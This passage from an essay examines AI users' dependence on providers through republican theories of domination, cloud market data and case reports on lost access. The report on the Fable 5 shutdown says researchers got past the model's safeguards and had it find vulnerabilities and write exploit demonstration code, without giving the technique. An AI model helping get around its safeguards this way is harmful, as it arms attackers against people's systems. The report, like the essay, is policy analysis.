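On all these views, we look for an obstacle and then for whoever is behind it. Theorists of structural domination instead begin with the positions people occupy. Pettit thinks a mugger dominates his victim, but Gädeke sees a dilemma in that view. If the ability to shoot is enough, a mugger in a park dominates everyone he has noticed, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If only the person at gunpoint counts, domination requires interference, and Pettit's theory loses what made it distinctive.

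Gädeke's solution is to ask what supports the mugger's power. Where police and courts punish mugging, his power depends on luck and ends when somebody stops him, so he is dangerous but dominates nobody. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, he could rob a woman in front of witnesses and get away with it. There he dominates the women he has noticed, but not the men, because the courts would punish him for robbing a man. Countless other people, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents, sustain his power over women by accepting or excusing what he does. Even a woman who never meets a mugger lives under norms that lower her standing and that she cannot change, which Gädeke calls systemic domination.

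No one has to plan this kind of power. A husband under sexist marriage laws dominates his wife whether he enjoys his privileges or resents them. The provider's power over the translator is also robust in some ways. A hacker who takes down the model has the law against him, like the mugger in the well-policed park, whereas the provider can rely on courts to enforce its terms and on clients who won't pay for slower work. The translator helps maintain that power, since each job she accepts at the lower rate makes the rate more normal for her colleagues.

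But on this account, robust power is not enough for domination, which must also deny someone equal standing. Gädeke gives the example of language, whose rules constrain people but do not usually dominate them, because all speakers help to make and change the rules. Translators are not a despised group, and weak bargaining power is different from low standing. The term "domination" would fit better if a customer's word carried no weight against the provider's automated records, or if only the provider could say what its rules meant.

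Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, gives institutions a larger role, holding that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. By analogy, laws that let companies rewrite their terms at will would dominate the translator, and moving to a kinder provider would not help. Gädeke disagrees, holding that a system has no power beyond that of the people who act within it.

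In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis proposes a three-party account of structural domination. Adam and Eve live alone on an island. Eve falls into a pit by accident, and Adam, who could pull her out without any loss to himself, demands that she do the housework forever in return. Adam dominates Eve, but not structurally. Vrousalis then adds a Regulator who pushes women, and only women, into pits. Adam makes the same offer, but his hold over Eve is now a kind of sexist domination. Vrousalis suggests that under capitalism the state is a plausible candidate for the Regulator's role between owners and workers.

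The version without the Regulator matters just as much for unplanned dependence. Nobody dug the pit for Eve, yet Adam still exploits her. Likewise, a provider could exploit the translator's dependence without having caused it. It is less clear who or what the Regulator would be in her case. It might be the courts that enforce the provider's terms, or the clients' shared idea of a fair price. In a comment on Vrousalis's post, the philosopher Anca Gheaus similarly asked whether a sexist norm that Adam and Eve have internalized could play the Regulator's role. If norms can play that role, structural domination may be very common.

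Labour markets are the most familiar example in this literature, and Lillian Cicerchia and others have written about structural domination in them. *Up Close and Personal* examines Alex Gourevitch's argument that a worker has many masters. One is her boss, and the others are all the owners of productive property, whose readiness to defend the present distribution of property means that she must work for somebody.

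### Can there be domination without a dominator?

Critics reply that a structure can cause misfortune or injustice, but that domination requires someone who dominates. Pettit allows that poverty, sexist norms and one-sided bargaining rules exercise "a sort of structural domination", but only because they make it easy for particular people and companies to dominate others. He rejects the broader idea that impersonal forces are objectionable whenever people fail to control them. He objects that this would imply people ought to regulate unplanned changes in their language, as the Académie française tries to do.

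*Up Close and Personal* adds that Gourevitch's list of masters has no natural end. If factory owners belong on it because they defend private ownership, so do think-tank employees who write in favour of free markets and workers who are ready to uphold property law. It is simpler to say that all these people help cause the boss's domination of the worker, and to oppose what they do for that reason. Similarly, the translator could object to the pressure of falling rates without calling her clients dominators.

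One case is hard to treat this way. American towns and cities competed to attract a new Amazon headquarters, and places in such a competition change their laws to please a company that may never come. No company dominates them yet. *Up Close and Personal* answers that a town that does this is inviting domination, which is a good reason to oppose the conditions behind the competition. But the town has already given up some control over its laws, and it may get no employer in return. "Injustice" would be an adequate word for this, and "structural domination" might be too, but the choice of word matters less than whether the remedy addresses the competition between towns or only the company they want to attract.

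Sometimes one agent interferes while another dominates. If a kidnapper forces a man at gunpoint to guard a prisoner, the guard does not dominate the prisoner, because both are subject to the kidnapper's will. Similarly, if a government orders a provider to cut off every user in some country and threatens its directors with prison, the government controls what happens to those users, and the provider is in nearly the same position as the guard. This excuses only what the order required. If the provider also refused to return the users' files when it was free to return them, that refusal would be its own act.

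Companies more often blame the market. Michael Thompson argues that a factory owner who moves production abroad follows the logic of the economy, so the workers depend less on him than on the system. *Up Close and Personal* replies that even if competition determined every commercial decision, an employer could still harass staff or interfere in their politics, because those choices hardly affect profits. It adds that competition rarely determines even commercial decisions. Drawing on Serena Olsaretti, the paper counts a choice as involuntary when every alternative would push the chooser below an acceptable level of well-being. Someone who gives a highwayman money to avoid being killed meets that test, but an employer whose alternative is a lower profit does not.

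A provider that retires an old model when it could afford to run it for another six months is therefore making a choice, even if its investors would have complained about the expense. Thompson is still right about prediction, since we would learn more about what the provider will do next year from its costs and competitors than from its directors' character.

### Separating harm from blame

Patrick Day, whose defence of the intention view Brookes discusses, gives an example that closely resembles an unplanned service failure. An employer locks up and goes home, forgetting that his secretary is working late. He is mortified in the morning, and she forgives him. In a second version, he locks her in deliberately because he thinks she has been slacking, and she is furious. Day concludes that only the deliberate act violated her right to liberty. But she spent the night locked in the office both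 times, so her reactions are at least as good a guide to whether he was to blame as to whether she was free.

Intent affects how much blame someone deserves, and it can make a harm insulting as well, even when it doesn't change which options a person has lost. If the translator discovered that an employee had closed her account out of spite, she would have a reason for anger that a faulty update would not give her.

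Intent also gives some indication of what will happen again, because a person who locks someone in as a punishment may well do it again, but accidents recur too. Suppose the translator has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a deliberate suspension that would cost her 600, and an accidental failure costing her 360 happens once every three years. Her expected annual loss is 1.20 from suspensions and 120 from failures. She would be wise to prepare for the failures first, even though a suspension would make her angrier.

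The remedies also differ. Penalties may deter a deliberate suspension and an independent reviewer may reverse one, but neither helps much against a fault nobody knew about. Backups, a second supplier or insurance would help with such a fault. Compensation could cover her lost income in both cases.

Vrousalis also notes that someone can hold an unjust power without being blameworthy for holding it. Husbands dominated their wives under nineteenth-century British marriage law. *Up Close and Personal* compares a husband who campaigned against that law and never used his powers with a bachelor who publicly defended it. Only the husband dominated a wife, but the bachelor deserves more blame. Good intentions therefore do not remove domination, but a provider's critics cannot infer from its power that it means harm.

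### Who must act when no one is at fault

Someone may have a duty to reduce the translator's dependence even if nobody deserves blame for it. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she has to leave her flat and cannot afford the deposit on another. The landlords and others she deals with follow the accepted rules, and no individual wrongs her. Under what she calls the social connection model, Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such an outcome shares responsibility for working with others to change the process that produces it. This responsibility does not involve punishment for the past. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others.

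In the translator's case, the provider has the most power and makes the most money. Her clients could pay for some work to be done more slowly, and a professional association could bargain over terms that no freelancer could change alone. Translators have the strongest interest in reform, so Young would expect them to take part in it too.

In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) thinks the social connection model is inadequate, as are models that give the task to whoever caused the outcome or is most capable of repairing it. She worries that people may reproduce domination while trying to promote justice. A hardship fund would be an example if the provider alone decided who received money. The translator might be better off, but she would have one more reason to stay in the provider's favour.

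Gädeke argues that dominators, the people they dominate and peripheral agents all bear political responsibility, because each helps to reproduce the structure by occupying a place in it. On her view, they should acknowledge that place and undermine it, while outsiders have a more limited duty to support them. She distinguishes this political responsibility from moral responsibility for what people do within the structure. The provider could therefore have a duty to give up some of its power even if it had never misused that power.

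A duty to fight her own dependence may seem harsh on the translator if it requires her to give up the model, since that would put 80% of her income at risk for a change she could not bring about alone. The duty is more reasonable if it requires only what she can do without much sacrifice, such as keeping her own copies of her glossaries or supporting her association's demands.

### When the provider foresees the dependence and profits from it

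Dependence that began by accident may later be maintained on purpose, because providers study their customers. Suppose 10,000 translators use an AI service, and leaving would cost each of them 50 a month, spread over a year. The provider could raise its price by 40 a month, collect an extra 400,000 a month and lose few of them. If a new export tool cut the cost of leaving to 5 a month, the provider could collect at most an extra 50,000 a month by raising its price. An analyst at the company works this out, and the managers decide not to build the tool.

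At that point the dependence is part of the managers' plan. They did not create it, but they maintain it because their income relies on it. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still work without the effect. The price rise would fail if customers could easily leave, so their dependence is a means. By contrast, a provider that makes its model more accurate may foresee that translators will practise less as a side effect, but it would earn just as much if they kept up their skills.

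On the causal view, this change makes no difference to the translator's freedom, since the obstacle is the same. On the responsibility view, the managers can no longer plead ignorance. On the intention view, the once accidental obstacle begins to restrict her freedom on the day of the decision, although her options do not change that day. This is an awkward result for the intention view, and suggests that it measures the managers' conduct more than her freedom.

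It is harder to judge a provider that foresees the dependence but does not aim to create it. In one experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and who says he does not care about the environment at all. Most people said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and he was just as indifferent, most denied that he helped it intentionally. People may therefore call a provider's foreseen harms intentional partly because they already disapprove of them. If so, arguing over whether the provider intended the dependence could fail to settle what it owes its users.

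The complaint against the provider is that it knew of a cheap way to make customers less dependent and refused it in order to charge them more. Profiting from their dependence isn't enough to make it guilty, since electricity companies do that too. If the provider had built the export tool, thousands of customers would still have needed a model for their work, but they would have had much less reason to fear its next price rise.

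## Market data: how few providers there are and what leaving costs

The provider that refused to build an export tool could raise its price because leaving cost each customer 50 a month. Thirty rivals instead of three would not have changed that. The number of providers and the cost of switching between them are separate facts, and market researchers publish far more about the number. Their figures are fairly good for cloud computing, less complete for chips and poor for models.

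### Who supplies the computing

The research firm Synergy estimates each company's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. It counts rented computing, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that customers spent $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and that AI services made up about a third of the total.

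*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defined its markets more narrowly and found more concentration. It covers Britain and the European Economic Area, and separates raw computing, such as processing and storage, from the platforms on which customers build and run applications. Microsoft and Amazon each supplied 30–40% of the raw computing in 2024. Both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which suggests that rivals were not forcing their prices down. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost those customers about £500 million more a year, but it offered this figure as an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

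The research organisation Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI computing capacity, measuring different chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The share owned by five large American companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned the most because of its TPUs, processors it designs itself. The figures are rough because most chip companies do not disclose exact sales and some owners are missing from Epoch AI's data.

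Ownership can also misrepresent dependence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns every TPU to Google, but notes that the chip company Broadcom plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic. If Anthropic buys TPUs instead of renting them, Google's share will fall, but Anthropic will still depend on Google's chip design.

Market shares are hardest to calculate for paid use of models. A customer can subscribe to a chatbot, pay the developer for each request, or reach the same model through a cloud company, whose revenue may then include the payment. Synergy's figures capture part of this business, because Anthropic and OpenAI now sell enough platform services to appear among the cloud companies. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre, AWS perd* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of all cloud infrastructure at 2%, or roughly $3.4 billion in the third quarter.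 This figure is a poor measure of Anthropic's position among model developers.

| What is measured | Where and when | Largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI computing capacity | World, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71% together | Epoch AI |
| Raw cloud computing | UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft 30–40%, Amazon 30–40%, Google 5–10% | CMA |
| Cloud platforms | UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft 20–30%, Amazon 10–20%, Google 5–10% | CMA |
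| All cloud infrastructure | World, July–September 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | TelecomTV |
| Cloud infrastructure sold by newcomers that develop their own models | World, July–September 2026 | SpaceX's AI business 3%, Anthropic 2%, OpenAI 1% | ChannelNews; TelecomTV |

Differences of a few percentage points between such market-share tables mean little. For the third quarter of 2025, the analyst firm Omdia put Amazon's share at 32% of a $102.6 billion market, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*, while Synergy's figures imply 29% of about $108 billion.

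### Evidence of competition

Market share does shift between the leading cloud companies. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three, ChannelNews reports. SpaceX's AI business, which launched its cloud services in 2026, has about 3% of the market, and CoreWeave, which specialises in computing for AI, has 2%. Still, the three largest companies together held 61% of the market, down from 62% a year earlier. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or be bought.

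In 2025 the CMA concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services. Selling access to models was then a small part of the big cloud companies' business, and few customers chose a cloud for its AI. The CMA expected that conclusion to become out of date, and it may already be, since AI now makes up a third of cloud spending by Synergy's count.

The market for AI models is more competitive than the market for cloud computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another several times, and newer models have repeatedly matched the abilities of older ones at a much lower price. Omdia's Rachel Brindley told Computer Weekly that companies increasingly require support for several models, because they want resilience and control over costs. By late 2025, Amazon's Bedrock service offered Claude and 18 open-weight models, which their developers publish so that others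 can run them on their own computers. Google's catalogue included Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from Chinese companies. Britain's government replaced the model behind GOV.UK Chat while it was still developing the service.

This is good evidence that customers have alternatives, but an analyst's judgement about what companies want is weaker evidence that many have switched. The translator benefits either way, because a provider whose model may be second-best in six months has less reason to treat her badly, and falling prices make a second subscription cheaper. But when models change often, she has to retest her instructions, because those she refined for one model may produce worse drafts with the next.

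Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the CMA. Small and medium-sized customers rarely use several clouds, and large ones that do still spend most of their money with one. Low switching does not prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay, and many told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they were getting. But many also thought that the cost of moving outweighed the benefit, and Microsoft and Amazon earn high returns, so satisfaction does not fully explain why customers stay.

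### Why many models can rest on few suppliers

A new cloud company must build data centres and fill them with servers, and it cannot recover most of that money if the business fails. Larger cloud companies also have lower average costs. Model developers can rent the computers they need to train and run their models, so new developers can appear while the suppliers stay the same. Each new developer is also another customer for chips and computing, so competition among developers can make their suppliers richer.

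Investments and supply contracts tie the layers together. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and the two renewed their partnership in October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which runs Claude on their processors. Amazon gains when a customer picks Claude on Bedrock, and still gains if the customer switches to another model there. The customer has a real choice of models but stays on Amazon's cloud.

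These ties may loosen if developers acquire their own computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) tentatively estimates that the leading developers still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although Anthropic and OpenAI could increase their share quickly over the next few years. Using more of it would make a developer more independent only if it owned the computers or could easily rent them elsewhere.

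### An illustrative exit cost

These figures are invented. The translator earns 3,000 a month, 80% of it from work that depends on one model. If that work stops for six weeks (1.5 months) and she earns nothing extra by translating by hand, she loses 3,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 3,600. That is six times the 600 a planned one-week move would cost her, because she has no working replacement for six weeks instead of one.

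Suppose instead she already has an account with a second provider, which lets her keep 70% of the dependent work. She loses the other 30%, or 1,080, so the second account saves her 2,520. But the second account saves her nothing if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company and that company fails.

| What happens | Dependent work she keeps | Loss over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Her only provider stops | None | 3,600 |
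| One provider stops and the other still works | 70% | 1,080 |
| One cause stops both | None | 3,600 |

A second account at 20 a month costs 240 a year. If it always works when the main one fails, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a six-week stoppage is above about 9.5%. If half of all stoppages affect both providers, the average saving per stoppage halves to 1,260, and the chance has to be above 19%. Even a good model may therefore not be worth buying as a backup if it runs on the same cloud as the main one.

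She may not be able to tell how much the two have in common, because services such as GOV.UK Chat do not always name all their suppliers to users. Even without a technical failure, a new law could stop both companies serving her country, or both could refuse the same sort of text.

### What makes leaving expensive

Much of the cost comes from connections between one company's products. Cloud services differ in their features and in the commands other software uses to control them, so customers who move have to rewrite some of their own programs. The CMA also found that staff skills often do not transfer from one cloud to another, and that providers explain too little about how to overcome the technical obstacles. The translator has a smaller version of this problem, because she knows which phrasing makes her model keep an author's jokes and would have to learn that again with another model.

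Stored material can tie a customer to a provider even when it is easy to copy. GOV.UK Chat, for example, searches official guidance using numbers that an Amazon model made from the text. If the government switched to another company's model, it would have to convert all the guidance again, because the new numbers could not be compared with the old ones. The computing might be cheap, but the team would also need to check that the search still found the right passages. An assistant's memory of its user, built up over two years, would be harder to move, because a new provider may not be able to use it even if the old one hands it over.

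Cloud companies have also charged customers egress fees for moving data out. These fall most heavily on smaller customers and on those that store a lot of data. A hospital with years of scans could face a large bill, while the translator's glossaries would cost almost nothing to transfer. Egress fees are therefore a bigger obstacle to changing clouds than to changing models, which mostly exchange text.

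Many cloud customers promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount, but the CMA found that rivals could still compete profitably for their business. It was more critical of Microsoft's software licences. Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers, so a company that leaves Microsoft's cloud may have to pay more for software it needs, such as Windows Server or a database.

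### Switching rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's Data Act limits what cloud companies may charge customers for leaving. In 2025, the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* described the law as capping switching charges at the provider's own costs and banning them altogether from 12 January 2027. Google had already begun waiving egress fees for departing customers worldwide in January 2024, and Amazon followed in March.

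If fees had been the main obstacle, switching should have become noticeably more common after that. The CMA still reported a rate below 1% a year in July 2025, though it was early to judge, since a customer might need years to plan a move. Fees are more likely just one obstacle among several. Even without them, a customer might have to rewrite half its software to switch.

Britain has so far relied mostly on persuasion. In 2025 the CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board accepted voluntary steps instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026), both companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days once a customer decides to move a service. For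 customers who use several clouds at once, they agreed only to lower the fees, which is less helpful to anyone who wants a standing backup. The board acknowledged that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026) reports on the CMA's first review of progress, in October 2026. Amazon and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) says that the spread of AI services gives customers "unprecedented freedom to choose". The CMA was less satisfied, and asked both companies to make it easier to manage users' logins across clouds and to move systems between clouds. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in November the regulator called for evidence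 from developers on those subjects. The CMA is now focusing less on the price of moving data and more on the work of making software run on another cloud.

The CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It wants to examine early on how Microsoft licenses its software to rival clouds and whether customers can choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replied that its products are open and work with other companies' products. According to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers, UK competition* (2026), the CMA may still open a full investigation into cloud services and plans another review in spring 2027.

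The evidence so far shows that companies have changed their charges and products, but not that customers find it easier to leave. Signs of success could include more switching or lower prices for customers who stay, since a provider may improve its terms to keep them. The CMA expects coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, to reduce some of the engineering work of a move.

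### Portability, open weights and public computing

The usefulness of portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere, depends on the data's format. The translator could use a plain list of terms and translations with almost any model. Two years of conversations would be less useful, because the preferences she cares about are scattered through them. A portability rule for AI services would help her more if it required the provider to export her instructions, corrections and glossaries in a form other programs could read.

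Open-weight models offer a different protection. Once the translator has downloaded one, its developer cannot raise the price of her copy, change how it behaves or delete it. She might accept a model somewhat worse than the best, since she was presumably content with weaker models a year or two ago. Her clients may not, if they now set deadlines on the assumption that she uses the newest one. She also needs a computer that can run the model. If she rents it from a large cloud company, she no longer depends on the developer but still depends on that company. But many companies can host the same open-weight model, so she could move it between them without learning how a new model behaves.

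Governments can also own computers and let others use them. Existing public schemes mostly serve researchers and young companies, not freelancers or benefits offices. They are unlikely to replace the cloud companies soon, because all owners outside the five largest, public and private, together hold only 29% of the capacity that Epoch AI counts. A modest public system could still keep an essential service running during a failure. It would need staff who had practised switching to it, and it would probably run on chips from the same few designers. Its users would also depend on the government's budget.

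Governments may have more immediate influence as customers. Microsoft and Amazon appear to be the largest cloud suppliers to Britain's public sector, and smaller providers complain that some contracts were not fairly open to competition, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*. A ministry could refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier showed in a working test that the service could run elsewhere. This would protect benefits claimants, who cannot choose the ministry's supplier, better than a rule giving them copies of their own data.

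### Few providers with easy exit, many with hard exit

A hypothetical country has two AI providers, each with half the market. Both use the same file formats and commands, so the translator can switch in an afternoon at a cost of 60. A second country has twenty providers with 5% each, but every one has its own format, so switching takes a week and costs 600. By the usual measures, the first market is highly concentrated and the second very competitive. Yet a provider in the first country could raise her price by only about 5 a month before switching would save her money over a year, against about 50 in the second.

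The twenty companies would probably compete hard for new customers, so she might get a generous offer when she signed up. The two companies might quietly agree to raise prices together, and then being able to switch easily would not help her. Market shares help a regulator judge that risk and estimate how many people a single failure could affect. To find out how dependent those people are, the regulator would also have to ask how long their last switch took, what it cost, and whether anyone has ever tested the backup.

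## Case reports: what happened when access was withdrawn

Few customers test a backup before they need one, so much of what is known about losing a provider comes from cases where customers lost access involuntarily. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending against cyberattacks.

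At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

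Lutnick did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., software that called either model got an error message pointing to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, according to aicentral's *Grounded*. An Indian software executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* gave a shorter time, under ninety minutes. Customers had no warning. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working.

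### The government's reasons and the company's

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It did not explain how they might do so. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

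Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, after losing a product over the claim being tested. But it had some outside support. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Nobody in the dispute denied that the bypass worked, but they disagreed about how much it added to what an attacker could already do.

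Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This earlier dispute gives some reason to suspect a further motive for the order, but does not establish one.

The order's legal basis was unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An essay from the Harvard Law Review points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, which includes Russia and China. His order nevertheless applied to foreigners of every nationality, and a Canadian programmer writing software for lawyers lost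 access.

### What customers lost

That programmer's employer, Legion, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion is a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, has developers in Canada and builds its platform on Anthropic's models (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), and said that each further day without the model eroded its ability to survive (TechSpot, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

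Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* notes that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. Legion could still use Opus 4.8, which had been among Anthropic's best models until that week. Legion also had strong reason to describe its losses as grave, because it wanted the court to act quickly. It may well have planned its next product around Fable 5, but the suit is better evidence that losing the model disrupted Legion's plans than that the business could not run without it.

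Some companies may have started using Fable 5 without deciding to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warns of software that automatically adopts a provider's latest model. A company using such software would have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday. The firm also advises clients to check their promises to customers, data rules and industry regulations before sending work to a different model. A hospital or bank with a working substitute might therefore still have needed days of checks before using it.

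Customers had little chance to appeal. Anthropic could apply for licences, and its staff met officials almost every day. Legion had no part in those talks and could only sue. It did not blame Anthropic in its complaint. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion wrote that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of enforcement. That is accurate for Legion's Canadian staff, but American customers lost access because Anthropic chose the only quick way it had of obeying. A provider that could verify nationality might have kept serving them, though it would have had to collect passports or similar documents from millions of people.

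### The terms on which the models came back

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. It was to return to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as possible, so customers who used it through them had to wait longer.

The restored service differed from the one customers had lost. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 told users when this happened and passed the request to Opus 4.8.

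Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Anthropic had promised two weeks of included use and delivered about ten days. The price was $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $50 per million received, twice that of the older Opus 4.8. Someone who sent two million tokens and received half a million would pay $45. The complaints show that some customers were annoyed, but not how many or whether any lost work.

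The government came out of the dispute with more influence. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to important new models, assign staff to work alongside them, share reports of bypasses quickly and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

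Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but said that officials should use it only through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Philosophers in the republican tradition ask for much the same from anyone who holds power over others, so Anthropic's customers could reasonably ask this of Anthropic too.

### OpenAI and Cursor

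On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. OpenAI made the decision itself, under a contract that let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took Twitter over. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI, which SpaceX had also absorbed, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, which gave developers 76 days. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models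 in the meantime.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason that it did not mention, since it sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI was already both Cursor's supplier and its competitor before SpaceX became involved, so Cursor had been relying on OpenAI's restraint.

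Cursor did not depend on OpenAI alone. Developers choose a model from a menu, and the technology site tbreak noted that Grok, Claude and Gemini would all stay on it. Those who wanted an OpenAI model could still connect their own OpenAI account and pay OpenAI directly. Cursor would probably have lost some customers and the chance to offer OpenAI's next model, Astra, but it would still have had a product to sell. Developers who had built their habits around OpenAI's models would have found the change hardest, though we can't tell from the menu how many there were.

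In the end, OpenAI did not cut off Cursor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. By then Cursor was called Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company published the financial terms.

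The new protections fit OpenAI's stated reason for the notice, but they don't rule out a commercial one. Clubic repeats unconfirmed speculation from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

Developers had plenty of notice but nobody to appeal to. SpaceX could negotiate because it had things OpenAI wanted, whereas a freelance programmer could only wait or switch. OpenAI never withdrew access, so any programmer who spent October adapting her instructions to another model did unnecessary work. OpenAI's power to withdraw access could therefore waste her time even though OpenAI never used it.

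### A supplier that ran out of money

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed to give pupils and their parents information and advice. A small company called AllHere had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. In June AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline. The company went bankrupt, and in November federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating its revenue and customer base.

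Pupils lost this service because the company failed, not because anyone decided to withdraw it. The district could claim money in the bankruptcy proceedings, but an appeal could not restore the service because the company had almost no employees left. The district had paid about $3 million. Pupils lost little by comparison, because Ed had not had time to replace their teachers or school offices. If the chatbot had run for five years while the district cut its office staff, the same bankruptcy could have left many parents with nobody to ask.

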